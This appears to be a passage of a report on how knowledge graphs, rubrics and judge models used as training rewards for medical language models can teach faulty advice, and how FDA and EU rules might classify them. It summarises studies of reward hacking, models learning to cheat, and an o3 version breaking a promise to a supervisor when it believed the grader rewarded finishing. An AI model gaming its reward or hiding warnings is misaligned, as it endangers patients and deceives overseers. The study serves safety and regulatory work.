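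Errors seem to be more common for less familiar conditions. In *Import What You Need* (2026), two physicians reviewed 240 small groups of links. Every link was correct in 96.7 percent of the groups for common diagnoses, compared with 90.8 percent for rare ones. Results were more favorable in *Text-Attributed Knowledge Graph Enrichment with Large Language Models for Medical Concept Representation* (2026), where two clinicians gave links inferred by a language model an average of 4.84 out of 5. But they rated only 50 links, all from the ten most frequent types of relation.

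These are research graphs, and a graph that pharmacists compile may well be more accurate. Zeng and colleagues report 83.8 percent agreement between annotators on the relations in a sample from Lung-R1's graph, but this measures how consistently people labelled the text, not whether the relations are true.

Training can also multiply or concentrate the errors. A question built from three links is sound only if all three links are correct. At ChronoMedKG's error rate, about 20 percent of three-link paths would contain at least one wrong link if errors occur independently. Lung-R1 drew extra questions from the less connected regions of its graph. If those regions resemble the rare diagnoses in the physicians' review, the extra questions came from the least reliable part of the graph.

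However, a false entry can change the model only if some of the model's answers agree with it. If all four answers to a question correctly warn that fluconazole raises warfarin levels, they all lose about the same amount of reward, and the model learns nothing from the entry. A model that gives the false version 2 percent of the time will do so at least once in about 8 percent of groups of four answers, and in 28 percent of groups of 16. Facts that appear throughout the medical literature therefore have some protection, and obscure ones have much less. Training on worked examples can remove this protection. In both Lung-R1 and Kansal and Jha's project, a language model wrote the examples from the same graph that later supplied the rewards, so the model being trained could learn a mistake from a false entry and then be rewarded for repeating it.

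In *The Mechanism Matters*, Syed (2026) deliberately varied the quality of a graph, although the learners were simple programs moving around a grid. To reach its goal, a program had to pick up a key and open a door. Three facts in the graph mattered, such as "key opens door", and Syed deleted them or replaced them with false ones. In one design, the graph determined which actions the program could take. The program's learning score was 0.75 with all three facts, 0.34 with two, and 0 with false facts, which made the graph block actions that the task required. Without any graph, the score was 0.39. In another design, the graph only supplied bonus rewards, and the score with false facts was between 0.36 and 0.42, about the same as without a graph.

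That harmless result does not apply to medical rewards like Lung-R1's. Syed's bonuses follow a rule called potential-based shaping, under which the program gains a bonus when it moves to a more promising position and loses it when it moves away. The bonuses can therefore speed up learning but cannot change which behaviour earns the most in the end. The program also received a correct reward for reaching the goal. In Lung-R1, the graph score is part of the final reward and nothing cancels it, so a false entry can change which answer scores highest.

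None of these studies added a false link to a medical graph and checked whether it appeared in a language model's advice. The claim that a false entry can lead to bad advice is therefore an inference from how rewards work, supported by experiments on arithmetic and grids.

Someone could corrupt a medical source in the same way, by altering a few entries on dangerous drugs while leaving the graph's overall error rate almost unchanged. Syed's experiment similarly falsified only the facts that the task depended on. Corruption can also enter through the worked examples a model is trained on. Gupta and Joshi describe a coding study in which 1.2 percent of the worked examples contained cheating. Two of the six models trained on them began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all.

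### Missing and outdated facts

Lung-R1's formula rewards the model for leaving out claims that are missing from the graph, even true ones. The answer in the previous section included one missing claim and scored 0.75. It would have scored 0.86 without that claim, even if the claim was a true warning about a herbal remedy that also increases bleeding.

The model has an incentive to leave out partly supported claims as well as facts missing from the graph. A claim raises the score only if its credit is higher than the answer's average, so a partly supported claim, worth 0.5, lowers this answer's score. One short statement that the graph fully supports would earn the maximum score of 1.

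The rest of Lung-R1's reward limits the effect. The graph score counts for a quarter of the total, so dropping the warning raises the reward by only 0.027, while losing one of the five points for the main diagnosis would lower it by 0.1. But in the anticoagulant program, the answer key comes from the same graph and also lacks the warning, so an answer that omits it could still get full marks for its main recommendation. If four answers were equal except that one omitted the warning, that one would get an advantage of 1.7, the same as if it were the only correct answer. This prediction comes from the published formula, not from observing Lung-R1.

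A gap in a rubric has a different effect when the reward is a weighted sum, because a warning that the rubric doesn't list neither raises nor lowers the reward. Gupta and Joshi report that training with incomplete rubrics lowered performance gradually, whereas reversing the rubrics' criteria cut a score from 23.4 to 2.9.

Even a large medical vocabulary can lack links for important concepts. Syed built a graph of 59 concepts from the Unified Medical Language System, which Kansal and Jha also used, and tested it on records of 16,912 intensive-care stays for sepsis. The graph did not measurably change the estimated quality of the treatment decisions that the software learned. Two of the five most important concepts, tissue hypoxia and organ dysfunction, had no links, and Syed thinks this may explain the result. The case is at most a warning about coverage, because the software was not a language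 model and Syed used the graph's bonuses to guide it.

An outdated fact reverses the reward just as a false one does, but a check at entry would not have caught it because it was correct then. Doctors once gave warfarin to most patients who needed an anticoagulant for atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder, but they now usually prefer drugs such as apixaban. A scorer using only the old guidelines would reward warfarin every time. If it used both old and new guidelines, it might accept either drug, and the model would keep whatever preference it already had. An old source also lacks recently discovered interactions, so the model again has an incentive to omit warnings.

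The fault can arise after training ends. Later releases of the drug-interaction graph can incorporate new evidence, but the anticoagulant program's weights still reflect the release its maker used in training. The program's advice gradually becomes wrong even though the program itself doesn't change.

Automatic quality scores offer limited help when a source changes. In *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used several language models to extract links from Chinese diabetes guidelines and gave each link a quality score. They then tested the score on a different guideline version and a different extraction model. It ranked a correct link above an incorrect one about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

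### When the scorer misjudges an answer

A scorer can reject a correct answer because of its wording. Zeng and colleagues reviewed 232 diagnoses that did not match the reference or that they could not verify. In 83 of them, the model had used an equivalent term, such as "pulmonary infection" for "pneumonia". Software that compared only the words would have marked these as errors.

Judge models can recognise synonyms, but they tend to be too generous. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several judges with a panel of three stronger models on medical rubrics. GPT-4o mini, which Gunjal and colleagues used as their judge, wrongly accepted a criterion in 10.3 percent of its verdicts and wrongly rejected one in 6.8 percent. For the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 4.8 and 3.2 percent. (These are shares of all verdicts,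 so they can't simply replace a and b in the formula above.)

Mahmoud and colleagues then trained a model with 7 billion weights on about 12,500 medical questions, once with each of these two judges. At regular intervals, they measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o mini, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The judge's initial errors were therefore a poor guide to what the model would learn from it, because training favoured the answers that the judge wrongly accepted.

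The damage also showed on HealthBench, the set of conversations with physicians' criteria. The model trained with the weaker judge improved at first and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving. This is direct evidence from medical training, although the panel was made up of models, not clinicians. Gupta and Joshi also list this result among those that rest on a single training run or a single pairing of model and judge.

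The judges' mistakes followed a pattern. In medicine and science together, Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups of similar size:

- The answer met only part of the criterion. A judge might credit "warns about bleeding and advises an earlier clotting test" for the warning alone.
- The judge assumed something that the answer had not stated.
- The judge accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic.

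The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but only about a seventh as many. A developer could therefore look for these patterns in advance, for instance by splitting compound criteria.

### High scores for worse answers

A better judge doesn't help if the rubric rewards the wrong things. Gupta and Joshi report that even with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, models that compared the answers without seeing the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent of the questions. Mahmoud and colleagues found that training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

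*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of this to the weighted sum. The paper reports on a model with 4 billion weights, trained three times on medical rubrics. Its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which test whether the answer gets the important decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

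Under this reward, points for minor advice can make up for a missing decision. Researchers altered the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Naming an additional medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than an ordinary paraphrase changed it. A model can therefore earn a higher reward by dropping the decision and adding a few medical terms.

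Cutting the answers by 42 percent did not change the score on the physicians' criteria, so length alone did not explain the loss. The model recovered about a third of the loss when the researchers changed the formula to group the same criteria and give credit for a group only if an answer met every criterion in it. Judge models did all the scoring here as well, so clinicians might find a larger or smaller decline, but two judges from different companies both preferred the untrained model's medical answers.

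Weighted rubrics and Lung-R1's graph formula thus have opposite effects on how much a model writes. The rubric adds up points, so more text can only help unless it triggers a penalty. The graph formula averages over claims, so extra text is a risk. A company's choice of formula could therefore make its program too wordy or too reticent, even if the medical facts stay the same.

A standard that suits most conversations can also be wrong for a particular treatment. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, tested four language models on 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure therapy, a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which patients retell a traumatic memory and deliberately stay with the distress. Three of the models told the patient "you are safe" in 34 to 42 percent of their replies. That would comfort most people, but it interrupts exposure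 therapy. In the highest-risk scenarios, three of the four models scored between 0.22 and 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness.

Suhas and colleagues blame the failures on safety training based on human feedback, but their evidence for this cause is weaker than their evidence that the failures occur. They compared four finished models, so their results can't separate the effect of that training from other differences between the models. The failures also varied widely by model. Of 274 replies that wrongly brought up crisis lines or emergency services, 139 came from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and two from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only six scenarios were in the highest risk group, and the three judge models often disagreed about what was therapeutically appropriate. Still, the study shows that behaviour which earns approval in general conversation can be clinically wrong,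 and an automated rubric written for general medical advice could also reward clinically wrong behaviour.

### Learning what the scorer wants

A model might also learn the more general habit of working out what its scorer rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for this habit in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. A model whose only goal is to do what its developers want should follow the leaders in both cases.

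*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Højmark and colleagues, describes a test in which a model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A version from late in training broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. More reinforcement learning had made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed would earn a reward.

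These were coding and honesty tasks in a large general model, and a smaller clinical model trained for less time may never develop the same tendency. If it did, the anticoagulant program could have learned in its general training that a herbal remedy increases bleeding and still omit the warning, because it had also learned from a faulty reward source that such warnings lower its score. It might then include the warning in a test that seemed to reward thoroughness, but omit it for a doctor whose question resembled those from training.

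## How existing law classifies a reward source

A false or missing entry in the drug-interaction graph can change what the anticoagulant program tells a doctor. Whether a regulator can demand an account of that entry depends on how the law classifies the graph, and neither the FDA nor the European legislature has addressed that question. Lawyers therefore have to fit the graph into a category written for another purpose. Five are plausible: training data, a reference standard, a development tool, a supplier's product, and a part of the device. These can overlap, so a company might owe duties under several at once. The scorer also needs a category, which isn't always the same as the graph's.

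### Training data

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the AI Act's definition of training data as "data used for training an AI system through fitting its learnable parameters". The anticoagulant program's learnable parameters are its weights. The practice questions plainly qualify as training data. So do the rewards, because the training software uses them to calculate which way and how far to move the weights, much as it would use the label "cancer" on a scan. Whether the graph qualifies is less clear, because the scorer uses its entries only to produce the rewards.

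The broad reading, which counts the graph as training data, seems better. The definition does not require the model itself to see the data. A company could reasonably object that radiologists label scans using what they learned from textbooks, which nobody calls training data, and that the category would have no limit if every influence on a label counted. But a radiologist judges each scan personally, whereas the scorer applies the graph's entries mechanically. If someone changed one entry from "slows the enzyme" to "speeds up the enzyme", the rewards on every question that depends on it would reverse.

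If the rewards are training data, the provider would have duties concerning the graph and the scorer even if a court decided that the graph itself was not training data. The European Commission's *Article 10* page lists these duties for high-risk systems. The provider must have suitable practices for the origin of the data, for preparation such as annotation and labelling, for assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, for biases that could affect health, and for gaps. The graph is the origin of the rewards, the scorer's work is labelling, and the rule that a partly supported claim earns half a mark is an assumption about what the rewards measure.

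The program's practice questions also come from the graph. A company would have the best chance of keeping its graph out of Article 10 if it took its questions from licensing exams and used the graph only for scoring.

The dispute does affect where the provider has to look for errors. Article 10 also requires data sets to be relevant and representative enough for the intended purpose, and as complete and "free of errors" as the provider can make them. If the graph is a data set, the provider has to check it for false and missing entries. If only the rewards are a data set, the provider has to check the rewards for errors, and a reward can match a false entry in the graph. Such a reward is correct if the company has said the rewards measure agreement with the graph, but wrong if it has said they measure the soundness of the advice. A notified body should probably read the company's statement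 of what the rewards measure before anything else.

Other parts of Article 10 apply better to some reward sources than to others. The provider must consider whether the data have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, which makes sense for patient records but not for facts about drugs. The duty to consider the geographical setting applies well to a graph. German doctors commonly prescribe phenprocoumon, a relative of warfarin that is not on the American market, so a graph compiled for American pharmacists might cover it poorly. A judge model is hard to classify as data, although its verdicts are labels. In *Baichuan-M3*, the rubric criteria changed during training, so the "data set" would be a series of versions.

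The Act defines "validation data" as data that developers use to evaluate a trained system and tune "its learning process", which loosely describes a reward. Calling the graph validation data would change little, though, because Article 10 covers training, validation and testing data alike.

Researchers who classify training methods with regulation in mind offer some support for the broad reading. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) sorts 48 ways of adapting an existing model. Among the kinds of data whose provenance matters, it lists "verifiable task data" alongside labelled examples and human preferences. (Reinforcement learning from "verifiable rewards" usually means training on tasks whose answers software can check.) The taxonomy is a vocabulary for documentation, not a legal opinion,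 and Afdideh and colleagues point out that the AI Act lacks a technical definition even of fine-tuning.

### A reference standard, or annotation

The closest American text is the data management section of the FDA's 2025 draft guidance. The agency wants to know about data because, in an AI device, "the model is part of the mechanism of action". It defines a reference standard as the best available truth about the condition of each patient, case or record. A biopsy result can be the reference standard for a scan. Companies need a reference standard to test a device, and the FDA notes that they may also use one to train it.

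A graph fits this definition poorly, because it contains general facts about drugs and nothing about any patient. The answer key that a company makes from the graph fits better, because it gives the right answer to one case. The graph is then part of how the company established the standard, and sponsors should describe that process anyway. A rubric that physicians wrote for one conversation fits best. The FDA also expects evidence from current medical practice that the standard is valid. The publisher of a graph compiled by pharmacists could probably supply some, but Mu and colleagues would find it harder because language models built their graphs.

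The FDA treats annotation, the labelling of data, as a separate subject. A reward is a label that the scorer attaches to an answer, so the anticoagulant program's training involved a very large amount of annotation. The table shows how the main items on both subjects apply to the program's graph and to a judge model.

| What the FDA asks for | Knowledge graph | Judge model | Assumes people? |
|---|---|---|---|
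| How the company established the standard | The publisher's method for compiling entries, and the company's method for making answer keys | The model, its version and its prompt | No |
| Uncertainty, and a plan for unclear or missing results | Matters most for missing entries, which the formula treats like false claims | Matters for verdicts that change when the judge repeats them | No |
| Clinicians' number, qualifications, grading protocol and blinding | Pharmacists wrote the entries but saw no cases | Nothing to report | Yes |
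| Variation within and between clinicians | The company could compare pharmacists on a sample of entries | It could compare repeated runs or different judges | Yes |
| Annotators' expertise | The pharmacists' qualifications | No qualifications; agreement with clinicians is the nearest substitute | Yes |
| Annotators' training or instructions | The publisher's editorial rules | The prompt | Written for people, but fits both |
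| Independent assessment by each annotator | Whether two pharmacists checked each entry separately | Whether several judges scored each answer separately | Yes |
| A plan for incorrect annotations | Correct the entry and find the rewards it affected | Find the affected answers and score them again | No |
| Version control | The publisher's release number | The exact model version, which a hosted service may replace | No |

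The detailed items about clinicians apply only if the standard rests on clinicians' evaluations. A company that asks three doctors to grade answers should therefore report who they were, what they saw and how often they disagreed, while one that uses a single judge model has much less to report. Yet Mahmoud and colleagues found that training can exploit a judge's mistakes. A reviewer could get some of the missing information through the general items on how the company established the standard and how uncertain it is, since these apply to any standard.

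Some items don't serve their purpose even when a company can comply with them. The FDA recommends that annotators work without knowing each other's decisions, so that one person's error doesn't influence the next. Two copies of the same judge model meet this condition, but they have the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes. Human annotators also usually label data that exist before training, and a reviewer can inspect the labelled data later. A scorer labels answers that the model writes during training, and unless the company saves them, nobody can find the ones the scorer labelled wrongly.

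Two less prominent items may cover the graph more clearly. Sponsors who take data from an existing database, such as the graph, should justify their choice. Sponsors who use synthetic data should explain how they generated the data and why the data suit the purpose. The FDA uses "synthetic data" to mean artificial data that imitate real patient data, which fits the program's invented cases well. The company could hardly explain how the language model produced those cases without mentioning the graph. However, all of these items are only recommendations.

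### A development tool

The binding American rules are the quality management system regulations, which now incorporate the standard ISO 13485. Three clauses of the standard require a manufacturer to validate software, or show that it is fit for the job the manufacturer gives it. Clause 4.1.6 covers software in the quality system, 7.5.6 software in production, and 7.6 software for monitoring and measurement. FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) contains the agency's advice on meeting these requirements, and its approach extends to AI tools.

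It is unclear whether these clauses cover software that trains a model. The guidance covers software that automates production, inspection, testing or a quality system process. It also covers some development tools, but the examples are tools for testing the software that runs production equipment. None of the examples resembles a scorer that shapes the product's own behaviour. The guidance excludes the validation of device software and refers readers to *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), in which the FDA extended the duty to validate to software that manufacturers use "to automate device design". Training a model is a way of designing it, so the phrase would cover the scorer. However, the FDA was interpreting 21 CFR 820.70(i), a regulation it removed in February 2026 when it adopted ISO 13485.

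The older interpretation probably still applies. The new guidance replaced only Section 6 of the 2002 document, and the passage about design is in Section 2. The FDA has also described the ISO requirements, taken as a whole, as "substantially similar" to the old ones. ISO 13485 makes design and development part of the quality system, so software that automates a design step is software used in that system. Clause 4.1.6 would therefore cover the scorer, though the FDA hasn't confirmed this. *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance* (Craven, 2025) reported that the previous version left some concerns about validating certain tools unanswered.

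If the clause applies, the amount of work depends on the risk. The FDA considers the risk high when a failure could foreseeably cause a quality problem that compromises safety. Its examples include software that decides whether a product is acceptable with little or no human review, and software that adjusts a process in response to automated feedback. The FDA was thinking of factories, but a scorer that marks answers without a pharmacist's review, connected to software that adjusts the model's weights, comes close to both examples.

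In another pair of examples, the guidance treats software that restocks manufacturing materials as not high-risk if a qualified person checks the materials before use, but as high-risk if the software also does the checking. The company's best reply is that its tests of the finished program serve the same purpose as the qualified person's check. This argument is fair only if the tests would detect the effects of a faulty reward.

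Graphs, guidelines and rubrics are data, not software, but the manufacturer still has to validate the scorer for its intended use. If that use is to tell good anticoagulation advice from bad, a scorer that relies on a false entry will sometimes fail. The manufacturer could avoid this conclusion by defining the use more narrowly, as checking whether answers agree with the graph. It faces the same choice under Article 10.

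The reward formula is easier to bring under existing law. According to the FDA, a manufacturer that only enters temperature readings into a commercial spreadsheet may need to do little more than assess the vendor and set up the program properly, but one that writes its own formula to monitor a production process may have to validate that formula. By the same logic, licensing a respected graph would not excuse a company from validating its own rule for awarding half marks.

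Clause 7.6 applies more clearly if the company also uses the scorer to show that the finished program meets its requirements. The scorer is then a measuring tool, whatever it did in training. Gunjal and colleagues and Lu and colleagues each used a single judge for both training and testing, and a manufacturer might be tempted to do the same to save money.

### A supplier's product or service

The company licenses the graph from a publisher, so the rules on buying from suppliers may also apply. Clause 7.4 of ISO 13485 requires a manufacturer to choose and check its suppliers based on how the purchase affects the device, and the drug-interaction graph affects the device a good deal. The company might reply that it bought reference material, like a subscription to a medical journal, and not something that goes into a product. That reply would be more convincing if people read the graph and made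 the decisions themselves.

Either way, the duty falls on the manufacturer. The FDA took this position on off-the-shelf software in 2002: because the software's developer may not be directly responsible for complying with FDA regulations, the device manufacturer has to assess the developer's work and do whatever else is necessary. A publisher that refused to explain how its pharmacists check entries would create a problem for the manufacturer but would not itself break the purchasing rule.

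Europe's AI Act goes further, because Article 25(4) applies to both the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. In the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the provider and any third party that supplies "an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components, or processes" must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act.

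This list does not include data. The legislature added AI models in 2026, so a judge model from an outside company is covered, but a graph is covered only if it counts as a tool, a component or a service. Quarterly releases from a publisher could reasonably count as a service. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) treats data suppliers as covered by the article. For the purposes of Article 10, Schnurr suggests that they share information about the type and content of their data, any quality checks, known gaps and the results of bias assessments. A company that trains on a medical graph would want all of this information.

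The article also requires that the supplied item be "used or integrated in" the high-risk system, and the finished program never consults the graph. The Act's recitals explain its articles, and the relevant one, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, refers to supplies for "model training, model retraining, model testing and evaluation". It also describes them as "incorporated by the provider into the AI system", which is hard to apply to a graph that the program never consults. But if training supplies fell outside the article for that reason, the words about training would have almost no effect. Another passage in Article 25, on model contract terms, has the broader phrase "used for or integrated into", which easily covers the graph. On balance, the texts favour including it.

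How much the publisher must share depends partly on whether Article 10 covers the graph. Schnurr argues that a supplier must share only what the provider needs to meet a specific obligation, and that a request is easier to justify when the input has a large effect on the system's risks. If Article 10 did not apply, the company would have to base its request on another obligation, such as risk management or accuracy. Schnurr would also restrict the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and let them rule out high-risk uses in their terms. A publisher whose standard licence doesn't mention AI could then claim that it owes nothing. Article 25(4) doesn't contain this restriction. Schnurr proposes it to keep the burden off suppliers who don't know where their products end up.

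A group that publishes a medical graph under a free and open-source licence may be exempt from any duty to help those who train on it. The European Commission's *Recital 89* only encourages such groups to provide documentation, such as data sheets. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, so the developer of an open model that a company uses as a judge could have duties that the curators of an open graph don't. The company's own obligations are the same in both cases, so if it switches to an open graph to save the licence fee, it has to find out for itself what a commercial publisher might have had to tell it.

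Article 25(4) could also cover reward sources used by the supplier of an underlying model. The anticoagulant program's maker began with another company's general language model, and that company may have used medical rubrics or a judge model of its own. Schnurr's list for Article 10 includes information about the data behind a supplied model. If a supplier considers such details too sensitive to give to a customer, Schnurr suggests that it show them to a regulator or a trusted third party, but Article 25(4) does not currently provide a separate legal basis for disclosure to either.

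### Part of the device

If the company releases a second version of the program that looks up the graph whenever a doctor asks a question, the graph becomes part of the product, and the company has to validate the program with the graph in place. Under the AI Act's definitions, the entries the program retrieves are input data, meaning data "on the basis of which the system produces an output".

But this classification covers the graph only as a lookup source, not as a source of training rewards. The company might have trained the model with the January release and then updated the lookup copy every quarter. By December, the program could retrieve a warning about a newly discovered interaction while the model still favours answers without that warning. A reviewer who examined the December release would not be examining the version that produced the rewards. The scorer and the reward formula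 never enter the product, so this classification would not cover them.

The reviewer needs to know which release of the graph was used in training and which is used for lookup, because a language model combines what it retrieves with what it learned earlier. A company could also answer questions about training by pointing to the lookup, since anyone can inspect the current graph, but that answer would be sound only if the program just displayed entries.

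### What a reviewer can rely on

Until August 2028, a European notified body has to work with the MDR. Section 17 of Annex I requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking into account the development life cycle, risk management, verification and validation. This rule applies directly to the graph if the device consults it in use. If the graph was used only in training, the MDR has no training-data category for it, and no list of questions like the FDA's about reference standards or annotators.

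The notified body could still argue that training a drug-advice program on an unchecked source falls short of the state of the art, because no competent developer would do it. A manufacturer with good test results might persuade it otherwise. The MDR also requires manufacturers to control their suppliers, which covers the publisher about as well as the American purchasing rule does. A European company that follows ISO 13485 is subject to the same clauses on software tools as an American one, and it is just as unclear whether those clauses cover training.

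From 2028, Article 10 of the AI Act should give European reviewers the strongest basis, because it covers the origin and labelling of training data even on the narrow reading. Article 25(4) would help the company obtain the information. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets the Commission limit overlapping requirements, but this should not remove Article 10, because the MDR has no equivalent article on training data. To remove it, the Commission would have to decide that the general rule about the state of the art gives the same protection.

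The American position is weaker. The FDA's most specific questions are in a non-binding draft, and the binding rules on software tools and purchasing don't mention training. The best argument is that the scorer automates part of the design, so the company must validate it for its intended use. Even then, the company might satisfy a reviewer by showing that the scorer follows the graph, without showing that the graph is right. The FDA could fix much of this when it finalises the draft by extending the items on clinicians and annotators to automated scorers and their sources.

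Neither system clearly classifies the reward formula, which made a large difference in Kansal and Jha's experiments. A European reviewer could ask about it under Article 10, which also covers "relevant design choices". An American reviewer would probably have to treat it as part of the scorer.

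## What testing the finished device can and cannot show

A reviewer can have the anticoagulant program tested on thousands of cases without first settling how the law classifies the graph. The FDA's current ideas about generative devices also start from the finished product.

### The case for judging only the product

Only the program's advice can harm a patient, and testing that advice covers everything that shaped it: the graph, the reward formula, the underlying general language model, the prompt and the screen the doctor reads. A record of the reward source covers only one of these, and it can mislead a reviewer. Kansal and Jha found that a poor formula can spoil the rewards, so a respected graph doesn't guarantee a good model. A flawed source doesn't prove that a model is bad either, since the faulty tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* did little overall harm.

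Regulators also approve products that nobody fully understands. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, though researchers still disagree about how it works. Regulators accept it because trials showed that it helps patients. By the same reasoning, a company that can show its program gives safe advice shouldn't also have to explain how training produced that advice.

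The developer of the general language model underlying a device may not want to reveal any medical rewards it used in training. The FDA, as quoted by Innolitics, refers to a "limited incentive to disclose". If regulators insisted on a complete history of rewards, they might have to refuse every device built on a commercial model, however well it performed. The manufacturer can, however, test its own product without anyone else's cooperation.

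The comparison with lithium is weaker than it looks. Regulators also inspect the factories that make lithium tablets, because a trial tests some tablets and patients take others. Every hospital gets an identical copy of a program, but doctors will ask it about cases that were not in the test. Lithium presumably works by the same chemistry in later patients as in those in the trial, whatever that chemistry is. Correct advice on 1,000 drug combinations is weaker evidence about the next one, because a different entry in the graph may have shaped the advice on that one. The case for judging only the product therefore depends on how well the tested cases represent the untested ones.

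### The FDA's discussion paper

The fullest official version of this approach is FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026 with 26 questions for the public. The agency describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper proposes no policy change, sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it discusses. Formal policy may take a long time. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA issued a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the main guidance followed years later.

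The paper's starting point is a grid for judging the risk of each software function. The horizontal axis measures how independently the function acts, in four steps:

- It gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
- It directs someone to act, for instance by telling a patient to go to an emergency department.
- It takes action under a clinician's supervision.
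- It acts entirely on its own.

The vertical axis measures how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low on the grid, while advice on adjusting insulin is high, even though both only provide information. A program that on its own prescribed antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank below one that on its own started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

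Several details can change a function's place on the grid. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make a firm recommendation less directive. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists other factors the FDA is considering, including whether the user is a patient or a professional, a generalist or a specialist, and whether a long conversation becomes more directive over time. Because the anticoagulant program directs doctors towards a prescription and a mistake could cause a fatal bleed, the program would belong near the top of the grid, in the second of the four steps. The company would have to expect demanding tests. But Covington notes that the FDA's paper doesn't explain how much testing each part of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to device classes I to III.

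The company would test the product as doctors will use it. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA as excluding evaluation of "the foundation model standing alone or other isolated subcomponent". This makes sense because the prompt, any document lookup and the interface can all change the advice. But the graph used for rewards isn't a subcomponent of the anticoagulant program, so it is further from the FDA's attention than the foundation model is.

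### A licensing exam for software

The FDA calls its approach "competency-based" and models it on how doctors qualify. Innolitics names three papers the agency cites: Freyer and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Patel and Blumenthal (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2026), and Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (*JAMA*, 2026). The last sets out a licensing framework. In a passage Eglovitch quotes, the FDA attributes to two recent studies the view that generative AI is "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current device rules. Those studies propose rules modelled on medical training, licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

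The board exam approach is attractive because nobody expects a medical student to prove that they can handle every case they will ever meet. The FDA likewise thinks it "may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input", as Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) puts it. But licensing boards don't rely on exams alone. An American doctor normally also needs a degree from a recognised medical school, and accreditors examine what the school teaches. The FDA's approach has counterparts to the exam and to supervised practice, but its only counterpart to the school's curriculum is the idea of a voluntary file in which the makers of foundation models could describe their training. The comparison with doctors is therefore, if anything, a reason to ask what a model learned from.

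An examiner can also infer more from a person's exam answers than from a model's. A doctor who answers ten questions on anticoagulants correctly has probably learned the subject from lectures, textbooks, colleagues and patients, and will probably answer an eleventh correctly too. A model that has learned from one knowledge graph can answer the same ten correctly and get the eleventh wrong because of a single wrong entry in the graph.

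The FDA would divide the premarket evaluation into two parts. The first, benchmarking, means running the device through large sets of standard tests outside the clinic. Innolitics lists ten elements, and a company would choose the ones that suit its product. The table adds the training faults that each could reveal in the anticoagulant program.

| Element | What the tests would probe | Training fault it could reveal |
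|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Slow escalation, false reassurance, sending too many or too few people for urgent care | Urgent advice in the ninth paragraph |
| Staying within scope | Manipulative prompts, drift in long conversations, needless refusals | No obvious one |
| Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information | Firm advice from an outdated entry |
| Clinical knowledge | Guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions, special populations | A false or missing interaction, if a question covers it |
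| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, premature conclusions | Not asking about kidney function, because no reward depended on it |
| Calculation | Doses by weight and kidney function, unit conversions | Confusion between 2.5 mg and 5 mg of apixaban |
| Communication | Clarity, empathy, coercive language, encouragement of too much trust | Answers that are too long or too terse |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, order of information | Advice that depends on a phrase the scorer favoured |
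| Subgroups | Demographic groups, dialects, levels of literacy | Weaker advice for groups that the source covers poorly |
| Agentic skills, for software that acts | Safe planning, noticing tool errors, human checks before irreversible steps | None, because the program only advises |

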